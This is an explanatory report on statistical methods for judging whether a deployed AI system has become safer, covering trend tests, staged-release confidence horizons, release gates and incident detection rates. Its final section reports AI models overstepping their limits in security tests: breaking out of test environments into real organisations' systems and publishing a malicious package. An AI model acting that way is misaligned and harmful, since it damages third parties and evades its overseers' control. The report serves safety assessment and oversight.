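Suppose there were 100 failures in 100,000 baseline sessions and 50 in 100,000 recent ones, checked once. With a 2.5% error for each bound, the baseline risk could plausibly be as low as 81 failures per 100,000 sessions, and the recent risk as high as 66. Since 66 is below 81, the data support a claim that risk fell by at least 18%. With 70 recent failures, the upper bound would be 88, which is above 81, so the data would not support a claim of any decline.

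Bounding each count separately is stricter than necessary. A direct comparison of 100 failures with 70 gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.01, because both counts are unlikely to be misleading in opposite directions at once. The direct test is better for a single comparison planned in advance, but separate bounds are more useful when the evaluator intends to keep checking.

In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) describe a related reversal, in which the gambler bets that the risk is *below* a fixed limit. If she wins enough, the evaluator can declare the system safe, and under stationarity that verdict holds indefinitely. A claim that the risk has fallen contradicts stationarity, so the guarantee can't support it. When the risk varies, winning shows only that it was below the limit at some point, not necessarily now.

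The choice of confidence sequence raises the same problem. The tightest kind that Podkopaev and Ramdas used before release requires every case to have the same failure probability. For the running risk after release, they recommend another kind that requires only independent cases. With it, an evaluator can claim that the average risk over a stated recent period was lower than the baseline average.

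### How many sessions does it take?

For a single planned comparison of two failure probabilities, p₁ earlier and p₂ later, both of them small, the number of labelled sessions needed in each period is roughly

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.645 limits false claims of a decline to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a decline that is real.

| Earlier risk | Later risk | Labelled sessions per period | Expected failures, earlier and later |
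|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 3,700 | 37 and 19 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 37,000 | 37 and 19 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,250 | 278,000 | 278 and 222 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 | 37 million | 37 and 19 |

To detect a halving of the failure probability, the evaluator needs about 37 failures in the earlier period, whatever that probability is. If failures are a thousand times rarer, she has to label a thousand times as many sessions to find them. Detecting a fall of one fifth takes more than seven times as many sessions as detecting a halving.

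These are minimum figures. If the evaluator uses two separate bounds, as in the reversed test, she needs 77,000 sessions per period to show a fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, roughly double the minimum, even with no margin and a single look. Repeated checking and incidents with shared causes raise the number further. No feasible number of sessions is enough for the worst harms, which may never have happened. The evaluator can still count a more common failure that might lead to the harm, but she needs a separate argument that their rates rise and fall together.

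### Getting by with fewer labels

Labelling 37,000 sessions by hand is slow. Another AI model can do the grading, but if it overlooks some failures, the risk estimate will be too low. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* describes how to correct for this with a small number of true labels. For example, an automated grader might find failures in 3% of a large unlabelled sample. In a smaller sample that people also label, it finds failures in 4% of sessions and they find them in 5%. The grader's rate there is one percentage point too low, so adding one point to the 3% gives a corrected estimate of 4%.

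The correction is right on average even with a poor grader, but a good grader makes the estimate less noisy. In one experiment, a small language model answered exam-style questions, and after step 200 the questions were chosen to be too hard for it. Each step had 1 true label and 15 unlabelled answers. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500 on average, compared with step 530 for true labels alone. With GPT-4.1 as the grader and a refinement that adjusts how much the estimate relies on it, the alarm came at step 450 on average.

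That is a modest saving, and it may be smaller for rare failures. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 500 human-checked sessions will usually contain one failure or none, which is too few for a reliable correction. An evaluator also needs true labels from both periods. If she measures the grader's errors only in the baseline period and users then move on to tasks where it misses more failures, the estimated risk will fall even if the actual risk has not.

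*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* goes further by using no labels after release. It covers models that keep adjusting to incoming data, so a fall in their risk would not count as unaided, but an evaluator of a frozen system might still find the method useful. The method treats the model's uncertainty as a sign of error, using thresholds set on 1,000 labelled cases from before release.

The alarm went off within 25 steps on images with severe added noise, for each method of adapting the model, and did not go off on undistorted images. It also went off for a model that had broken down during adaptation and was giving every image the same label.

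There are good reasons not to use this method to support a claim of decline. Its guarantee assumes that uncertainty still separates right answers from wrong ones well enough after the data change, and checking that requires labels. In the experiments, this assumption failed persistently in only one case, a model that did *not* adapt. The method also gives only a lower bound on the risk in use, whereas a claim of decline needs an upper bound. When the prediction-powered study ran it on images with slowly worsening noise, it never raised an alarm, although both methods that used true labels did.

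### Why an average since launch reacts late

An average since launch is slow to show a fall, and it can also make a rise look like an improvement. Suppose a system fails in 2% of its first 10,000 sessions and then in 10% of later sessions, because users have found a new way to misuse it. The average since launch takes another 6,000 sessions to reach 5%. Until then, anyone comparing it with an earlier baseline of 6% would report an improvement.

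The exam-question experiment had the same delay. The hard questions began at step 200, but the average since launch didn't cross the permitted level until step 280. Statistical uncertainty then delayed the alarm until step 500.

Timans and colleagues therefore test the *current* risk, without requiring independent cases. They evaluated their betting method on a classifier of satellite images, trained on 11 years of pictures and tested on the next five. A test based on the average risk since launch rejected some of the classifier's settings too early. The betting method limited false alarms and detected violations sooner than the other methods that also limited them.

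In the satellite data, the unchanged classifier's error rate dipped slightly in the second year of the test and then rose sharply. An evaluator who stopped at the dip could have reported an improvement just before the rise.

Using only recent data lets a monitor react faster. Timans and colleagues kept the latest 50 observations in one experiment and the latest 365 in another. But a short window contains less evidence, and they caution that false alarms become more likely if the recent cases happen to be misleading. Evaluators should also fix the window's length in advance, since if they try several, they will probably find one that shows a fall.

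Another option is to start a new test every month and run them all side by side. Xu used such a rule to detect changes in the mortgage model. It ensures that the average wait for a false alarm is at least 20 months, but it no longer limits the chance of *ever* raising one. That guarantee may be enough for a monitor that prompts a closer look, but it's weak support for removing a safeguard.

Xu's results also show that the direction of a change can be unclear from such an alarm. One alarm indicated that the link between scores and repayments had strengthened in August 2019, but the link was slightly weaker on average from that month on than before.

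### When the mix of cases changes

When interest rates fall, more borrowers refinance and so repay their mortgages early. A model that predicts early repayment can therefore be wrong about how many loans will be repaid while still ranking them correctly. Xu separates the ranking from the count by taking each month's number of repayments as given and looking only at which loans were repaid.

Xu applied this to a large set of loans from Freddie Mac, a US mortgage company. For each month, Xu kept the real loans and number of repayments, then randomly redrew which loans had been repaid, holding the link between scores and repayments constant. For a model retrained every January, the redraws reproduced 78% of the monthly variance in its measured ranking ability between 2004 and 2015, and 70% from 2016 to 2025. The 95% intervals are wide, starting at 57% and 48%, but much of the variation could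 arise without any change in that link.

An AI evaluator could do something similar by scoring each session's danger before she knows how it ended. If the incident rate halves at every score, the system has probably become safer in general. If each score carries the same risk as before but there are fewer high-scoring sessions, then the mix of use has changed, and the risk will rise again when dangerous work returns. This comparison requires enough incidents at each level of danger, which is harder to get than enough in total. Xu excluded months with fewer than five repayments from the slope analysis.

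### After a bad first month

Evaluators often start tracking a system because something went wrong, and this alone can create a downward trend. If a system averages 20 incidents a month at a constant rate, nearly one year in four will include a month with 30 or more. If such a month prompts the developer to start reporting monthly, the next month will still average 20 incidents, so the first report is likely to show a fall of about a third. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It happens because an extreme result is partly luck, which usually doesn't repeat.

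A standard test won't correct for a starting point chosen because of the data, since it assumes the two are unrelated. If the evaluator drops the first two months of the Laplace example and restarts the clock, six of the ten incidents remain, spread over ten months. U is then about −0.71 and the p-value 0.24, so much of the evidence for a decline came from those two months.

A new system also attracts people who want to try it out or break it, so its risk may be higher at launch and fall when they lose interest. Such a decline is real, but it is a poor guide to later months. It is safer to choose the baseline before seeing any counts, and to leave out both the launch period and any month that prompted the evaluation. An evaluator who chose the system because of a bad month needs a new baseline from later data, even though this delays the answer.

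### Extending the line

An evaluator can extend a fitted downward curve to forecast later incidents, but the forecast may be imprecise. With the ten incidents in the first year and *b* at 0.71, the power-law model predicts about six more in the second. Even with the first year's total held at ten, the 90% interval for *b* gives a range of three to twelve. That range also doesn't account for the possibility that the decline stops.

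Zhao, Salako and colleagues considered this kind of extrapolation for self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). Companies that test such cars on public roads in California must report disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the software. The number per mile tends to fall as a company's cars cover more distance. The researchers had earlier fitted reliability growth models, a family of curves similar to the power law, to 51 months of Waymo's data. The forecasts were useful for planning road tests, but the researchers argue against using them to decide whether a car is safe.

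One reason is that disengagements don't measure safety. A nervous driver may take over when there is no danger, and an inattentive one may miss a dangerous situation that happens to end well. As the software improves, drivers are likely to trust it more and watch it less closely, so disengagements could fall partly for that reason. Reviewers could likewise flag fewer of a chatbot's answers because they have come to trust it. Publishing disengagement figures also gives companies a reason to lower them without making their cars safer.

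Their other objection is that a downward trend over many software updates doesn't mean every update was an improvement. The latest one may have made the car much more dangerous, and a forecast based on older data won't reflect that until failures occur. A frozen AI system has no updates, but its surroundings can change just as abruptly. If someone publishes a new jailbreak, a curve fitted to the previous months will give the wrong risk for the next day.

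Zhao and colleagues allow a limited role for extrapolation. An assessor could use a forecast as one of the prior beliefs in conservative Bayesian inference, which starts only from prior beliefs that can be justified and draws the most pessimistic conclusion they permit. The forecasting model would first have to be shown to be reliable on past data, including at high confidence levels, so that about 99% of the predictions it made with 99% confidence were correct. Researchers have rarely checked reliability growth models that strictly.

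## What does incident-free operation at each stage of release show?

Trend tests need incidents, and a developer who releases a system cautiously may not have any. For example, a few hundred testers might use the system for a month without an incident, and the developer then has to decide whether to let in more people.

After *n* sessions without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure probability is at most 3/n, a bound statisticians call the rule of three. This assumes that sessions are independent and that each fails with the same probability *p*. The chance of *n* sessions without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/n and smaller when *p* is larger.

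After 1,000 clean sessions, for example, the limit is 0.3%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* warns surgeons against assuming that a technique is safe because no patient has come to harm. It takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. A surgeon whose first 30 patients all did well can rule out only a complication rate above about 10%.

Under this rule, claims about rare events require a very large amount of incident-free operation. In 2013, US drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. To be 95% confident that self-driving cars are no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate). The figure comes from a RAND Corporation study that *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses as its benchmark. Google once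 presented 1.4 million miles of road tests to the US Congress as evidence, which is about 0.5% of the 275 million.

### Using what is known beforehand

The rule of three leaves out what the developer learned before release. Bayesian methods can include it as a prior belief, but when there are no failures, the result depends heavily on which prior the assessor picks. Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that even priors meant to be neutral can give different results. After 998 clean sessions, treating all failure probabilities as equally likely gives an average estimate of 1 in 1,000, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral choice, gives about 1 in 2,000.

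Conservative Bayesian inference does not require the assessor to choose a full prior. She starts from a belief she can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the design target has been met", and uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the least favourable answer.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to a company that aims to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers and is 90% confident, before any road tests, that it has succeeded. Nothing is known about the other 10%. The least favourable possibility is that, if the company has failed, its cars are only just worse than human drivers, because much worse cars would soon give themselves away. The odds that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. If *h* is the human rate and *t* the target rate, the number of clean miles needed is

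n = ln(19/9) / (h − t)

or about 69 million, a quarter of what the rule of three requires. With only 10% prior confidence, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the company needs 476 million miles. A weak prior can thus cost more than ignoring prior knowledge altogether. And no distance is enough to show that the cars are *more* than 100 times safer, since the company never justified a belief about that.

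Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured how much a reliability assessment can depend on the assumed prior. They considered software that must handle its next 46 demands (occasions on which it has to work) with a probability of about 99%. An assessor who treats all failure probabilities as equally likely needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure. Salako and Muhammad then kept only how much probability that prior places on failure probabilities below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The requirement rose to 46,861. Most of the apparent evidence in the first calculation had come from the exact shape of the prior, which an assessor would struggle to justify.

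Winkler and colleagues prefer candid estimates to conservative ones, because cautious bounds can lead to bad decisions. If a hospital's current tool fails 1 time in 200 and a new one has run 300 sessions without a failure, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the new tool's failure rate at 1 in 100. A manager who compares that limit with the current tool's known rate will keep the current tool, even though there is no evidence in the record that the new one is worse.

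The objection is right when the hospital is choosing between two risky options, because it then needs its best estimate of each. A worst-case figure is more useful for deciding whether one system's risk is acceptable. Salako and Muhammad add that the least favourable prior changes with the question, so an assessor shouldn't reuse a conservative figure from one decision in another.

### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

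Developers of critical systems often claim failure probabilities far lower than testing could confirm. They base these claims on design reviews and verification, which can contain mistakes. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly such assessments can go wrong.

They start with a claim that the failure probability is at most qL. An assessor believes the claim with probability pL, and is sure that even if it is wrong, the failure probability is no higher than qH. There are then two cases. With probability pL the claim holds and the chance of failure on the next demand is at most qL. With probability 1 − pL it doesn't hold, and the chance is at most qH. Averaging over the two gives

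chance of failure on the next demand ≤ pL × qL + (1 − pL) × qH

In their example, the claim is 1 in a billion, the assessor is 99% sure of it, and the worst case is 1 in 1,000. The first term is negligible and the second is 0.01 × 0.001, so the bound is about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed figure. Strengthening the claim to 1 in a trillion would barely change the bound, but halving the doubt about the argument would halve it.

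Clean operation lowers the bound in two ways. It makes the original claim more credible, and it makes the worst case less plausible, since a system that fails 1 time in 10 would almost certainly not get through 1,000 demands. After *n* clean demands, the bound becomes

[pL × qL × (1 − qL)ⁿ + (1 − pL) × q × (1 − q)ⁿ] / [pL × (1 − qL)ⁿ + (1 − pL) × (1 − q)ⁿ]

where *q* takes whatever value makes the result worst. That value is roughly 1/n, which is low enough for the failures to have escaped notice so far and high enough to matter. The table applies the formula to an assessor who is 80% confident in a claim of 1 in 100,000 and puts no limit on how wrong the claim might be.

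| Clean demands so far | Worst-case chance of failure on the next one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 5 |
| 10 | 1 in 125 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,600 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 54,000 |

Bishop and colleagues use the same figures and conclude that the assessor needs about 1,000 demands without a failure before she can believe that the chance of failure per demand is no more than 1 in 10,000. This upper bound keeps falling with further failure-free demands, but never quite reaches the 1 in 100,000 that the developer originally claimed.

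### Why a clean record cannot show a decline

The formula assumes that every demand has the same failure probability, so the estimate in the table improves while the system's risk stays constant. A system whose risk had slowly fallen would produce the same table if it also had no failures.

If the earlier period had no failures, more incident-free sessions can't show that risk has fallen. The upper bound on the recent risk would have to be below the lower bound on the earlier risk, which is zero.

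A stage without incidents can support a claim that risk has fallen if an earlier stage had incidents. With 10 failures in the first 10,000 sessions, the lower bound on the early risk is about 4.8 failures per 10,000 sessions, allowing a 2.5% chance of error. A later run of about 7,700 sessions without a failure would then be enough to conclude that the risk had fallen, if the evaluator checked only once, at a planned point. The evaluator would still have to show that the users and tasks in the two stages were comparable.

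### The confidence horizon

Before widening access, a developer mainly needs to know how likely the next stage is to pass without an incident. It can answer this without first determining the failure probability. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates the confidence horizon, which is how much future operation a developer can claim will be incident-free at a stated confidence.

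Their simplest version starts from one prior belief, the probability P₀ that the system has no fault of the relevant kind and so will never cause the incident in question. Nothing is assumed about how often a faulty system fails. After *n* clean sessions, the chance that the next *m* are also clean is at least

[P₀ + (1 − P₀) × (1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) × (1 − q)ⁿ]

where *q* is again the least favourable failure probability.

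For instance, a developer with a P₀ of 0.92 and 10,000 clean sessions might want to know how likely the next 50,000 are to be clean. The least favourable faulty system fails in about 1 session in 27,000. It had a 69% chance of completing the first 10,000 sessions without failing, so the clean record has lowered the chance that the developer has such a system only from 8% to 5.7%. If the developer has one, it has an 84% chance of failing at least once in the next 50,000 sessions. The overall chance of a failure is therefore 5.7% times 84%, or 4.8%, so the developer can be just over 95% confident that those sessions will be clean.

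For a given prior and confidence level, the horizon is a fixed multiple *k* of past clean operation. Here *k* is 5. Bishop and colleagues calculated the prior needed for other multiples:

| Horizon as a multiple of past operation (k) | Prior needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
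| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

After a period of incident-free operation, a developer who was initially only 50% sure that the system was fault-free can be 95% confident that it will run without incident for another fifth of that period. To have the same confidence about a period 100 times as long as the record, the developer would need to have been about 95% sure at the start that the system was fault-free. The record therefore adds very little confidence about the distant future, although it adds a lot about the near future.

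The horizon measures operation, so how long it lasts depends on how fast use grows. With a constant number of vehicles and a *k* of 5, two clean months give enough confidence for the next ten. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time. After *t* years, the horizon *h* in calendar time then satisfies (t + h)² = (k + 1) × t², so

h = (√(k + 1) − 1) × t

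For a *k* of 5, this is about 1.45 times the period completed, so one year without incidents covers roughly the next year and a half at any constant rate of production.

If production speeds up, the horizon shrinks, because a larger fleet uses up the permitted operation sooner. After five incident-free years at a steady production rate, the horizon is 7.2 years. Opening a second factory of the same size cuts it to 5.8 years, and quadrupling production cuts it to 4.5, although no vehicle has become less safe. After production quadruples, the horizon takes about three more incident-free years to recover.

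The horizon shortens most in calendar time when a pilot ends. In another of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles run for 24 months in a controlled environment such as a mine, and the factory then starts adding ten a month. The pilot has produced 120 vehicle-months of incident-free operation, which gives a horizon of 600 vehicle-months. The original five vehicles would have taken ten years to use that up, but the growing fleet takes about ten months. If the factory adds only three vehicles a month for the first year, the horizon falls only to 15.4 months.

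### From testers to everyone

The same calculation works for an AI system if sessions replace vehicle-months. In this invented example, the developer has a justified prior of 0.92 and starts with testers who run 2,000 sessions a day. Every 30 days, if there has been no incident, the developer widens access as far as a 95% horizon allows.

| 30-day stage | Sessions a day | Clean sessions by the end | Horizon for the next stage |
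|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 2,000 | 60,000 | 300,000 |
| Limited customers | 10,000 | 360,000 | 1.8 million |
| More customers | 60,000 | 2.16 million | 10.8 million |
| Most customers | 360,000 | 12.96 million | 64.8 million |
| Everyone | 2.16 million | 77.76 million | 388.8 million |

General release begins after 120 days without an incident. If the developer had gone straight from limited customers to everyone, users would have reached the horizon of 1.8 million sessions in 20 hours.

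The first stage has no earlier operating record to draw on, so its assurance comes entirely from the prior. The prior also limits the risk of the whole programme. Only a faulty system can cause an incident, and the developer initially put the chance that the system was faulty at 8%, so the chance of any incident across all five stages is at most 8%. If the developer was overconfident at the start, every later row of the table is wrong too.

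The table also holds only if sessions in the next stage resemble those in the earlier ones. Bishop and colleagues warn that summer driving is a poor sample for winter, and that a single test vehicle can't cover every region where the future fleet will run. Similarly, testers of an AI system may be employees who know its limits and never connect it to a real bank account. A developer can reduce the difference between stages by choosing customers for the limited release at random from the waiting list instead of picking the most enthusiastic.

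Releasing a system in small stages also limits harm only if the harm grows with use. Shevlane and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable and poorly aligned model could pose extreme risks even in a restricted, small-scale deployment. If one failure could be catastrophic, even a trial with 200 people might be too large.

### Can a language model be free of faults?

Bishop and colleagues consider a failure probability of exactly zero plausible for very simple systems, but not generally for complex vehicle controls that depend heavily on machine learning. It is even less plausible for a large language model, because the model accepts any text a user can type and people keep finding jailbreaks. For a harm such as giving forbidden instructions, an honest assessor would put the chance that the system is fault-free close to zero, which would shrink the confidence horizon to almost nothing.

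For some harms, a separate, simpler mechanism may justify a high prior that the harm will not occur. Self-driving cars usually have safety monitors that can brake if the car approaches a fixed obstacle too quickly. Bishop and colleagues think that such a monitor could be simple enough to verify thoroughly in a mine or factory, though not in ordinary traffic, where dangerous situations are harder to recognise. Similarly, an AI assistant might be able to request a payment while ordinary banking software refuses every transfer that a person has not approved. Engineers could check the banking software line by line, so a prior of 0.92 that no unapproved transfer will occur might be reasonable. They would still have no evidence from that check about whether the assistant gives bad medical advice.

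A developer could claim only that the failure probability is extremely low, not that it is zero. This barely changes the horizon if the expected number of failures at that rate is negligible over the period in question. In the staged release above, a rate of 1 in 100 million meets this condition in the early stages, adding at most 0.3 percentage points to the risk in the limited-customer stage. It does not meet the condition in general release, where it would give a 48% chance of at least one incident in 30 days.

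This version also limits how far operating experience can lower the estimated failure probability. If the developer initially believed only that the probability is below 1 in 1,000, the method will still assume it is 1 in 1,000 after a billion demands without a failure. Bishop and colleagues accept that this would be neither useful nor credible, and suggest that the developer keep gathering other evidence, such as simulations, to support a stronger belief.

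The prior itself needs a basis. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a small part of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That part claims that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. It has seven components, all of which must hold. If they are independent, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each one, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95.

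For a prior of 0.92, each component would need about 98.8%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach such levels for claims about future attacks, and these components were only a fragment of a full argument. Several independent lines of evidence for the same claim might make it easier, since one could then fail without invalidating the rest. Barrett and colleagues also note that developers have a motive to judge their own systems favourably, and recommend that outsiders search the argument for flaws.

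Prior testing can't easily remove this doubt, because there may be many problems that are each too rare to show up. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) gives the example of events that each happen once in 100 million miles. A company that has collected 100 million miles of road data will have missed a substantial fraction of them. If it has missed 50, its cars will still meet one of those 50 every 2 million miles on average. Language models probably have the same problem, since strange requests may be common as a group even if each one is rare.

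### After one incident

With the fault-free prior, a single incident reduces the guaranteed chance of future clean operation to zero, no matter how many clean sessions come before or after it. The incident proves that the system has a fault, and the assessor never stated any belief about how often a faulty system fails, so the guarantee has to allow for the worst case, in which the system fails nearly every time.

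Bishop and colleagues defend this reaction in the early stages. If a car is supposed to have fewer than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, a car that meets this target has at most a 0.1% chance of an accident in its first 100,000 kilometres. But even a car that exactly meets the target will have an accident eventually. The chance reaches about 10% by 10 million kilometres and 50% by 70 million, so treating an accident at that stage as proof of failure would reject many acceptable systems.

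Salako and Muhammad show that a conservative assessment can recover from an incident only if the assessor starts with a fallback belief about systems that are very reliable but imperfect. In their example with 46 future demands, one failure raises the total number of demands needed by between 12% and 55%, depending on the threshold the assessor sets for "very reliable". If the fallback belief is too weak, no failure-free run is long enough. In this example, the assessor must have some prior reason to believe that the failure probability is below about 1 in 4,600.

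Verifying that a harm is rare still takes a lot of operation, even with a good fallback. Zhao and colleagues calculated how far self-driving cars must drive to support the claim, with 95% confidence, that they cause fewer than 4.12 deaths per billion miles. With no deaths, the rule of three would require about 730 million miles. With one death, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely requires 1.15 billion miles, and the conservative method with 90% prior confidence requires 3.88 billion.

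A developer will often repair the fault and want to restart the count. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright, who found it more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. The developer may have good evidence that the repair worked, but has to make that case separately.

### What a gate should fix in advance

Shevlane and colleagues describe safe deployment as gradual, with the developer increasing a model's exposure to the world as evidence about its safety accumulates. A gate is the decision whether to move from one stage to the next. Because a single incident can erase a developer's whole confidence horizon, the developer will be tempted to decide afterwards that the incident was the user's fault or too minor to count. It should therefore write down what counts as an incident before the stage begins, preferably with examples,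 and have someone who doesn't depend on the release going ahead classify borderline cases.

It also has to specify the unit of exposure and the number of clean sessions required. In the staged release above, the gate after the limited-customer stage would require 360,000 clean sessions and permit at most 1.8 million more before another decision. Only sessions in which the harm could occur should count toward either figure. The gate should also include a waiting period, because users may not discover some incidents until weeks later.

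Exposure depends on more than the number of users. Shevlane and colleagues list other adjustable features of a deployment that affect its risk, including how long the model can act without human involvement, which tools it has, whether customers can fine-tune it, and how closely the provider monitors its outputs. If a developer admits ten times as many customers and gives the model web access on the same day, the earlier incident-free sessions provide little evidence about the new arrangement. A better plan would change the number of users and the tools at separate gates, and follow each new tool with a small release stage.

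Counting incidents is also a slow way to learn. Koopman and Wagner propose a "positive trust balance" for developers who have to release self-driving cars before they can collect enough accident data to prove them safe. The developer first needs a reasonable expectation of safety, based on sound engineering and as much testing as is practicable. It then has to keep reducing the uncertainty with data from the road, within a company culture that takes safety seriously. A pilot needs the same initial expectation at its own scale, and a promise to fix problems later doesn't justify starting with poor quality.

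Near misses are especially useful for this because they are usually much more common than accidents. An AI developer might count the times a person stopped an agent just before it deleted the wrong files. A gate could then require no wrongful deletions and fewer than, say, five near misses in 100,000 sessions. The developer could also run a trend test on near misses, if it has evidence that their rate rises and falls with the rate of wrongful deletions.

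Koopman and Wagner link such indicators to the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Clean sessions can raise the probability that an assessor gives to one of its claims, but other evidence from operation can undermine a claim without any incident. For example, the case for admitting more customers may rely on staff being able to shut the system down within a day. If a drill shows that it takes three days, that claim is false, however many clean sessions there have been. Under Barrett and colleagues' method, every claim that depends on it also loses its support, including the claim that the next stage is safe. The developer has to repair the argument or the shutdown procedure before admitting more customers.

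Shevlane and colleagues want this review to continue after general release, with the developer able to restrict or end the deployment at any time. The gate should specify how to return to the previous stage as well as how to advance, including who can order a return and how quickly customers would lose access. Otherwise, the developer may find after an incident that its customers have come to depend on the system and that withdrawing it would also cause harm.

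Koopman and Wagner also expect the developer to correct the cause of each near miss. This is sensible for safety, but it means that any fall in risk from one stage to the next is at least partly due to those corrections. An evaluator could test whether the surroundings alone are becoming safer by keeping a copy of the unrepaired version and running it in isolation on a random sample of tasks from each stage, using current versions of the software and websites those tasks involve.

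## How can a real fall be separated from weaker measurement or unrecorded changes?

Trend tests and release gates both take the incident record as accurate, but a record contains only the incidents that someone noticed:

recorded incidents = exposure × failure probability × detection rate

The detection rate is the share of incidents that get recorded. Suppose a system causes 200 incidents in each of two equally busy periods. If reviewers catch 50% of them in the first period and 30% in the second, the recorded count drops from 100 to 60. Chance alone would produce a drop that large only about one time in a thousand, so a trend test will correctly detect a fall in the count, even though the risk has not changed.

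Detection can weaken when a company cuts its review team, or when users stop reporting faults because nobody answered their earlier reports. It can also be close to zero from the start, as several AI developers found in 2026.

### Breaches that nobody had noticed

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs searched, a model had broken into real systems, which belonged to three organisations. The earliest breaches happened in April. The models were supposed to attack practice machines and had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

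Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and 15 real systems ran it. PyPI's security systems caught the package and removed it after about an hour, but nobody traced it to an AI model until the July review.

These were tests before release, not public use, but any incident record can miss failures in the same way. With no known breach in 141,006 runs, the rule of three, which assumes that every failure is seen, would have put the breach rate below about 1 in 47,000 with 95% confidence. Counting the six runs found later, the rate is at least 1 in 23,500.

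The July count was too low. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed another breach, from January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. Anthropic says its first search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for an outside investigation. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had a model review the 9.2 million flagged. The review found the four known incidents and no others as severe.

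That is reassuring, but four incidents are a small sample for testing a search. A method that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the wider scan. The outside investigator is METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its report of 5 November on Anthropic's use of AI in research is separate from this investigation, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out.

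Other developers' records had similar gaps. OpenAI learned in August that it had accessed an Australian Medicare portal in June. Google confirmed in September that intrusions had taken place in May, though it may have known about them well before then. The Straits Times also reports that OpenAI agents hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and that the company chose not to disclose this until Reuters did. An evaluator who relies on public reports therefore needs to know both what share of incidents a company detects and what share of those it publishes.

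### Allowing for late discovery

Late discovery makes recent months look safer than they were. Suppose a system causes 100 incidents every month, and the company discovers 40 of them by the end of that month, 70 by a month later, 90 by two months later and all 100 by three months later. At the end of April, its record has 100 incidents for January, 90 for February, 70 for March and 40 for April. At the end of any later month, the record will have the same apparent 60% fall over the latest four months.

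The evaluator can allow the same amount of time for discovering each month's incidents. If she counts only incidents discovered by the end of the month in which they happened, she gets 40 for each month. She could also divide April's 40 by 0.4, the share normally discovered that early, to estimate April's total of 100. Both methods assume that the pattern of discovery delays stays the same. A special review like Anthropic's changes that pattern by uncovering several months of incidents at once.

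Past delays also tend to understate future ones, because the slowest discoveries haven't been made yet. Anthropic's longest known delay was about three months in July and about seven by the end of August.

Each incident entry needs the dates of the event, its discovery and its publication. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an incident tracker, is dated 1 September but describes breaches between April and July. Plotting such entries by their listed dates would make the September count too high and the counts for the earlier months too low.

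### Measuring the detection rate

The most direct way to measure detection is to plant test incidents and count how many the reviewers find. If they find 50 of 100 planted incidents in the first period and 30 of 100 in the second, the evaluator can correct the two counts:

100 / 0.50 = 200 and 60 / 0.30 = 200

The corrected counts are imprecise. If reviewers find 30 of 100 planted incidents, the detection rate could plausibly be from 21% to 40%, so the second corrected total could be between 150 and about 280, even before allowing for chance in the 60 real detections. Narrowing this range takes several hundred planted incidents per period. They also have to be as hard to spot as real ones, and reviewers must not know which incidents are planted.

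Test incidents should be planted at the point where the system runs, so that they pass through logging, storage and review like real ones. Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts altogether. Incidents planted in the transcripts it did search would have given a good detection rate without showing that others were missing.

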